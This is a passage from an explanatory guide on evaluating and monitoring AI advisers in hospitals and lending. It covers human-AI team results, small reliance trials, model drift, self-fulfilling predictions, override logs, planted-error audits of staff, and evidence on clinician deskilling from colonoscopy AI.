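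People working with newer AI still do worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues put this loss at 0.35 and the gain over people alone at 0.53. The loss estimate is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments measured how the AI did alone. AI agents also found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some figures may contain unnoticed errors.

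Trials with doctors fit the same pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues.

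These results don't mean that an organisation should remove the person. In a written case, the doctor and the model read the same text, so the doctor can add only judgement. At work, users often know things that the adviser doesn't, which may be why the child-welfare teams studied by Grimon and Mills seemed to do better than the algorithm alone. The law may also require a person to decide, in which case the relevant comparison is between people using the adviser and people working unaided.

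A field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows a third possibility, in which the adviser is weaker than the person but the combination doesn't produce the kind of gain seen with the birds. Researchers randomly varied whether a judge saw a risk score and recommendation for each arrested person before deciding on bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the recommendations didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions on cash bail, and that following the algorithm alone would generally have given worse results than the judge's own decisions.

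Organisations may do better by dividing work between a person and the AI than by having a person review every recommendation. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better combined results when the two handled different parts of a task. As with explanations, this compares different experiments. In their 2024 analysis, they had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to establish a benefit.

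### How far the experiments apply to real work

Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, reviewed recent experiments and concluded that researchers largely overlook realistic decisions. Of the 22 experiments in an earlier review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used novices and 7 used a simulated AI. The safeguards improved reliance in 7 experiments, worsened it in 5 and had no clear effect in 6.

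A loan officer has more relevant knowledge than a novice paid to judge hotel reviews, more to lose from a mistake, and a queue of other applications. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that online workers gained less from AI than other participants did, so results from online studies may not transfer to professionals. The mixed results of the 22 experiments are therefore a reason to test a safeguard, but not a reliable estimate of its chance of success.

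Experiments with professionals can be unrealistic in other ways. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the figures from the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues don't carry over directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The planted errors were also frequent. Radiologists who meet a wrong suggestion once a month might be less alert than the participants and do even worse. But they might instead do better, because they would have the patient's earlier images and could consult a colleague.

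Field trials are more realistic but usually can't include planted errors, because these would harm real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help. Statistical software could hardly distinguish the two sets of notes, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot. But the comparison doesn't show what the doctors would have done if the chatbot had been wrong.

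### Running a small trial

An organisation can get more relevant evidence by testing a safeguard on its own staff, using past cases so that nobody is harmed. *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft report by Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025), recommends testing with users because safeguards against over-reliance can backfire. The following plan needs ten users for about three hours each.

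1. **Choose one safeguard and set a rule for adopting it.** The rule should state how many wrongly rejected recommendations the organisation would accept for each extra error caught.
2. **Collect 60 past cases with known outcomes.** Use 40 on which the adviser was right and 20 on which it was wrong. Its own mistakes from a silent trial are better than invented ones.
3. **Split the cases into two equal sets, each with 20 right and 10 wrong recommendations.** Half of the users judge set A with the safeguard and set B without it, and the other half do the reverse. Vary which condition comes first.
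4. **Keep the conditions normal.** Use the usual software, time limits and targets, and don't tell users how many recommendations are wrong.
5. **Record the final judgement and the time taken for every case.** Ask for a first judgement only if users will also give one in daily work, or if deciding first is the safeguard being tested.
6. **Count the results for right and wrong advice separately,** then adjust them to the adviser's real error rate.

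Using each case only once per user ensures that no improvement comes from seeing a case twice. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* has this common flaw, because 42 physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases without AI and then with it on the same day, so some of any improvement could come from the repetition. To test training, however, the organisation should randomly assign some people to take the course and others to wait, because users can't forget what they have learned.

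Suppose the trial gives these results, with each column combining all ten users:

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 10 of 200 | 24 of 200 |
| Correct decisions in the trial | 220 of 300 (73%) | 226 of 300 (75%) |

The safeguard seemed to help in the trial, where a third of the recommendations were wrong. If only a tenth were wrong in daily work, 1,000 cases would include 100 wrong recommendations and 900 right ones. Users would catch 20 more errors with the safeguard but reject 63 more correct recommendations, so accuracy would fall from 88.5% to 84.2%. The organisation should adopt the safeguard only if following wrong advice does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting right advice, and if users can spare the extra time.

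A trial of this size can detect only large effects. The 20-point difference in errors caught has a margin of error of at least 13 points either way, and probably more because each user and each case appears many times. If the result is close to the limit set in advance, the organisation should add users and cases before deciding.

Organisations with few suitable past cases can write realistic ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* used breast imaging cases that a language model helped create and experts reviewed. This makes a trial affordable, but written descriptions leave out the images that radiologists would examine at work. A builder or lender that invents cases should therefore include the drawings, bank statements or other documents that staff would use to check the advice.

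## Monitoring the adviser and its users after adoption

An adviser that passed a local test may still become less accurate as cases, practice and record-keeping change, which researchers call drift. Acting on the advice creates a separate problem, because it changes the recorded outcomes that developers later use to judge and retrain the adviser. Users may also check the advice less or lose the skill to work without it.

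### Ordinary drift

Suppose a lender's adviser learned from loans made when interest rates were low. After rates rise, borrowers with the same income and debts default more often, so the link between the inputs and the outcome has changed. If the lender starts advertising to students, the mix of applicants changes instead. If a branch starts entering monthly income in the field for annual income, the adviser's inputs are wrong even though the borrowers haven't changed.

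*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* shows how much retraining can help. The researchers trained a model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients would need a hospital bed, then ran it on records from 2018 to 2023.

| Retraining | Average AUROC | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.875 | 83.0% |
| Every six months | 0.893 | 85.9% |
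| Every three months | 0.892 | 85.7% |

Retraining helped a little, and doing it four times a year was no better than twice. A hospital that monitored only the original model's AUROC might have thought nothing was wrong, since it was 0.875, higher than the 0.860 in the training data. The model still ranked patients well, but its average daily error in the number of beds had grown from 0.04 to 7.4, which was too large for planning beds. Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

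Nobody acted on these predictions, because the researchers made them on old records. Retraining is riskier when people have acted on the advice.

### How good advice spoils the record

Suppose an adviser correctly predicts that 1,000 patients each have a 20% risk of death without treatment, so 200 of them would die if untreated. Doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk is above 12%, and the treatment halves the risk, so 100 die. The record now shows a predicted risk of 20% and an observed death rate of 10%. The adviser appears to predict twice the true risk, although its prediction for untreated patients was correct.

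A hospital that trusted this comparison might withdraw the adviser, and 100 more of the next 1,000 patients would die. Or the developers might retrain the adviser on the new records. If they did this every year using only the latest year's patients, they would get the following results.

| Year | Predicted risk | Do doctors treat? | Deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Yes | 100 |
| 2 | 10% | No | 200 |
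| 3 | 20% | Yes | 100 |
| 4 | 10% | No | 200 |

In the second year, the adviser scores these patients as safe because treatment has made them safer. The pneumonia model made the same mistake with asthma patients, but in that case doctors had decided on their own to give the extra care.

Keeping the old records only delays the problem. If the developers keep 1,000 patient records from before the adviser existed and add 1,000 new ones each year, the predicted risk falls from 20% to 15%, 13.3%, 12.5% and then 12%. In the fifth year the predicted risk no longer passes the threshold, and doctors stop treating these patients.

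Researchers call a prediction performative when it changes the outcome it is about. Scotland has faced this problem with SPARRA, a score that estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version and notes that family doctors could already see the third version's scores and might have acted on them. If doctors' help kept high-risk patients out of hospital, a new version trained on those patients' records would score similar people as low risk. Once the new version replaced the old one, doctors would no longer get the warnings that had prompted the help.

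### How bad advice can look accurate

Advice can also make itself come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to offer radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model to predict survival and treats only the patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients it would have helped.

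Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast tumours. Of those with slow tumours, 70 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast tumours, 50 survive six months with radiotherapy and 30 without it. When everyone gets radiotherapy, the model's AUROC is 0.60. After the hospital starts following the model, the AUROC rises to 0.70 because 20 more patients with a poor predicted outlook die.

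When the advice is good, the reverse happens, and the adviser's measured performance falls. Suppose the 1,000 patients at 20% risk share a ward with 1,000 patients at 10% risk. Before treatment, an adviser that tells the two groups apart has an AUROC of 0.60. Treatment lowers the first group's risk to 10% as well, so the AUROC falls to 0.50, which is no better than chance, even though the adviser helped save 100 lives that year.

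van Amsterdam and colleagues work out which direction to expect in a simple setting with two groups of patients, where doctors used to treat either everyone or no one. If they used to treat no one and now treat the high-risk group, a lower AUROC means the change helped and a higher one means it did harm. If they used to treat everyone and now treat only the high-risk group, the signs are reversed. Few real hospitals fit either description, because doctors usually treated some patients of each kind already. The example is still enough to show that a hospital can't read benefit or harm from accuracy alone.

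van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, in the same setting, that a model which is well calibrated both before and after people use it has been useless for treatment decisions. If patients with a predicted risk of 20% still die at a rate of 20% once doctors act on the prediction, the doctors' actions made no difference. This doesn't apply to an adviser with another purpose. A hospital that uses predictions only to decide how many beds to staff should want them to stay calibrated.

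### Keeping the record usable

The easiest remedy is to record what people did after each piece of advice. Suppose the adviser predicted that 20% of 1,000 high-risk patients would die. Doctors treated 800 of them, of whom 80 died, and left 200 untreated, of whom 40 died. The overall death rate was 12%, so the prediction looks far too high. If the hospital recorded who was treated, it can see that the untreated patients died at the predicted rate.

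The record should include the advice as the user saw it, the software version, the action taken, and the times of both the advice and the action. Staff will resent entering this by hand, so the software should take it from orders and payments where it can. Even a complete log doesn't remove confounding, since doctors may have left the 200 untreated because they looked well. If doctors follow nearly every warning, hardly any untreated patients will remain to examine.

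The log is also harder to interpret when the adviser prompts something that staff already did. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes four situations, in order of difficulty. In the easiest, the hospital introduces a new treatment together with the adviser. In the second, the adviser leads more patients to get an existing treatment. In the third, some patients who would previously have got the treatment no longer do, perhaps because no alert appeared. In the last, a new guideline or other software is changing treatment at the same time. A hospital should therefore record how often it used the treatment before it adopted the adviser, or it won't know which situation it is in.

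A more reliable remedy is to withhold the advice at random in a small share of cases and record the outcomes. Staff still give these patients their usual care, and may well treat some of them even without the advice.

In the example of the 1,000 patients, however, randomly withholding the warning would be indefensible. Withholding it from 5% of them would leave 50 patients at a 20% risk, and about five more would die than if their doctors had seen it. The hospital would learn little, because the margin of error on a rate of 20% among 50 patients is 11 points either way. Reducing the margin to 5 points would mean withholding the warning from about 250 patients, and about 25 more would die. Random withholding is acceptable when nobody yet knows whether the advice helps, or when a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse, as with advice on which patients to remind about appointments.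 The best time is therefore at adoption, before the organisation has evidence that withholding does harm.

The ACCEPT trial used this approach for AI that marks polyps during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Colonoscopy with and without the software was already part of routine care, so patients on the "off" days still got a standard examination.

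An organisation with several sites can instead let some of them adopt the adviser first, preferably chosen by lottery. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports on a study in which the American health service for veterans gave polyp-detecting AI to 42 randomly chosen sites. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. According to *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), this rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the sites with the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 sites without them. The comparison suggests a gain of 4.9 points, slightly more than the 4.2-point rise at the sites with the devices.

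When an organisation introduces the adviser at one site after another, patients at the later sites wait for something that may help them. Once every site has the adviser, no sites are left for comparison, so the organisation can't use this method to find out whether the benefit lasts. A lender with only three branches also has too few to rule out chance as the explanation for a difference between them.

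### Reading an override log

*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes that high agreement with an AI adviser may reflect either appropriate reliance or over-reliance. Software usually records how often users override the adviser, and managers may wrongly assume that a low rate means all is well. If the adviser is wrong in 2% of cases, an ideal user overrides it in those cases, while a user who has stopped reading the files never overrides it. A few dozen cases are too few to tell these users apart.

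Reviewers with equal override rates can also differ greatly in how many of the adviser's errors they catch. Suppose two loan officers each handle 1,000 applications, the adviser is wrong about 20 of them, and each officer overrides it 30 times. An officer's 30 overrides could include all 20 errors or none of them.

| | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
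| First officer | 16 of 20 | 14 of 980 | 18 |
| Second officer | 1 of 20 | 29 of 980 | 48 |

A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. If overrides fall from 5% to 2% over a year, the adviser may have improved after an update, or the staff may have grown tired of challenging its advice.

The log is more useful if it also records the user's reason, the time spent on the case and whether they opened the evidence behind the advice. An officer who accepts 40 recommendations in three minutes can't have read the applications. A senior colleague should also review a random sample of cases without seeing the advice. The sample should include cases where the user agreed with the adviser, because reviewing only the overrides would miss wrong advice that everyone accepted. Managers should avoid setting a target for how often users override the advice, because staff could meet it without checking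 anything.

### Audits with planted errors

A more direct way to test users' attention is to plant wrong advice and see who notices. Airports do this with baggage scanners. The software occasionally adds the image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. There is little published evidence on such audits for AI advisers.

If a user misses a share $m$ of errors, the chance of seeing at least one miss in $n$ planted cases is

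$$1 - (1-m)^n$$

If a user misses 20% of errors, 14 planted cases have a $1 - 0.8^{14}$, or about 96%, chance of revealing at least one miss, while 13 would fall just short of 95%. Finding less frequent lapses takes more cases.

| Share of errors the user misses | Planted cases for a 95% chance of seeing a miss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |

One miss shouldn't count as failing, because even a careful user who misses only 5% of errors has a 51% chance of at least one miss in 14 cases. A user with exactly one miss in 14 could have a true miss rate anywhere from under 1% to about 34%, and a user with a perfect score could have a miss rate of up to 19%. Fourteen cases are enough to notice serious inattention in one person, but too few to rank colleagues.

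Results for a whole team are more informative than one user's results. If ten users each see 14 planted cases and together miss 28 of the 140, the team's miss rate is 20%, with a margin of error of at least 7 points either way. That is precise enough to show whether the organisation can count on its staff to catch the adviser's mistakes.

An audit of this kind deceives staff and could harm the people they serve, so it needs safeguards:

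- Use closed or invented cases that look like live ones. If the organisation has to use a live case, the software must reveal the error as soon as the user commits to a decision, before anyone can act on it.
- Tell staff that audits take place, though not when, and agree in advance that individual results will lead to training and not to discipline.
- Have an experienced colleague confirm that a competent user could spot each error from the information on the screen.
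- Include missed problems as well as false alarms, since people are less likely to notice an adviser's silence.
- Mix in similar cases with correct advice, and count how often users reject it.
- Keep planted cases out of the records that developers will use for retraining.
- Don't plant cases when staff are dealing with an emergency.

Planted cases should also be few compared with the ordinary workload. A loan officer who handles 40 applications a day sees about 2,500 in three months and would hardly notice 14 more. A surgeon who uses an adviser five times a month would see almost as many planted cases as real ones, so a separate exercise would work better.

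### Does working with an adviser erode skill?

Planted errors test how people perform with the adviser. An organisation also needs to know how they would perform without it, because software fails and sometimes has to be switched off. The most discussed evidence comes from four Polish centres that took part in ACCEPT. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

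| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate at which doctors found adenomas without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and focused when it is off. This seems more likely than forgetting, since the doctors had practised for 28 years on average and the change took only a few months. The researchers found no sign that doctors detected fewer advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer.

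Other things besides the use of AI changed between the study's two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors may have been more hurried, and the patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. She also says it isn't clear whether all the patients examined without AI in the second period were randomly assigned to that group.

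On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, below the same doctors' 28.4% before they had the software, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. The lower rate could mean either that the doctors were looking less carefully even with the AI on, or that the new patients had fewer adenomas and the AI was helping as usual.

If the decline was real, trials that randomly switch an adviser on and off can exaggerate its benefit, because using the adviser can make people worse on the days without it. Budzyń and colleagues observe that a comparison within the second period would show a 3-point gain from the AI, even though doctors had done better before it arrived. The veterans' study avoided this problem by comparing the AI with sites that didn't have the devices, and it still found a benefit.

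Later studies have not confirmed the loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted the colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

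| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp were 7% lower, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher, which excludes a fall as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors found more with AI. Their rate after its removal was also higher than at the start, but mainly because the three with the lowest initial rates did fewer than 30 colonoscopies each after the removal. When the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, almost none of this gain remained, so the inexperienced doctors apparently hadn't learned to spot what the software had been showing them. Some doctors did so few colonoscopies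 that a modest change could have gone undetected.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after the AI is removed. A third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), covered 4,712 patients at one centre over three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, but doctors may have improved for other reasons during that time, which could hide some loss.

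### Practice without the adviser

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established way to prevent loss of skill. Regular work without the adviser might help by preserving users' habit of searching a whole image or file and the independent judgement they need to override bad advice. It would also keep the organisation able to work when the software is down.

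But the Polish doctors worked without AI in 47% of their colonoscopies in the second period. If their skill or attention did decline, unaided work alone was not enough to prevent it. Practice would probably help more if people found out how well they did, for example by judging past cases whose outcomes are known. Using past cases also avoids the risk to patients of practicing without AI. If AI raises detection by 4.9 points, as in the veterans' study, a clinic that does 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without it will miss adenomas in about five more patients than if it used AI for all 1,000.

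Trainees are a harder case, because they may never have had the skill. According to Calafiore, an editorial published with the veterans' study warned that AI could hide a trainee's weaknesses until the trainee has to work without it. A cautious organisation would have trainees reach a set standard without the adviser before they use it, then retest them.

### A monitoring schedule

For a model that predicts when callers will hang up, *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* recommends quarterly retraining, continuous calibration checks, an alert when discrimination falls below a set level, and tracking changes in the inputs as an early warning. This schedule is sensible where a wrong prediction does little harm, but automatic retraining is dangerous once staff act on the predictions. Where the stakes are higher, the organisation also has to monitor the users and decide in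 advance what would make it stop using the adviser. The limits below are examples for a hospital or a lender to adapt.

| What to measure | How often | What suspends use |
|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs and number of alerts | Daily | A key input is missing in over 5% of cases, or alerts double without a known cause |
| Mix of cases | Monthly | A new type of case exceeds 10% of the total and nobody has tested the adviser on it |
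| Predicted and observed outcomes, separately for each action taken | Monthly | The gap is larger than chance allows, and the actions taken don't explain it |
| Overrides, plus a blind review of 50 random cases | Quarterly | The adviser's error rate is above the level set before adoption |
| Planted errors | Quarterly | The team misses more than a third of them |
| Final results, such as deaths or loan losses, compared with earlier periods or other sites | Quarterly | Results are worse than before adoption by more than a set margin |
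| Performance without the adviser | Twice a year | Staff fall below the standard for working alone |
| The full local test | After any update, retraining or new use | The new version fails the test |

Chance alone will trigger some of these limits if they are too tight. Among 500 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 100 should have the outcome, and the number will fall between 82 and 118 in about 95% of months. A hospital that tracks ten such figures every month would get about six false alarms a year. Widening the range to 73 to 127 would cut this to about one every three years, but the hospital would take longer to notice a real change. It could start an inquiry when a number falls outside the narrow range and suspend the adviser when one falls outside the wide range.

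If staff fall below the standard for working alone, switching the adviser off at once might do more harm than leaving it on. The organisation should bring in people who can still do the work, or have a second person check each case, while the others practise working unaided. It should also name someone who can suspend the adviser on the day any other limit is breached, without asking the supplier or the manager who bought it. Staff should rehearse a day without the adviser, because if they have never worked that way they will be under pressure to switch it back on.
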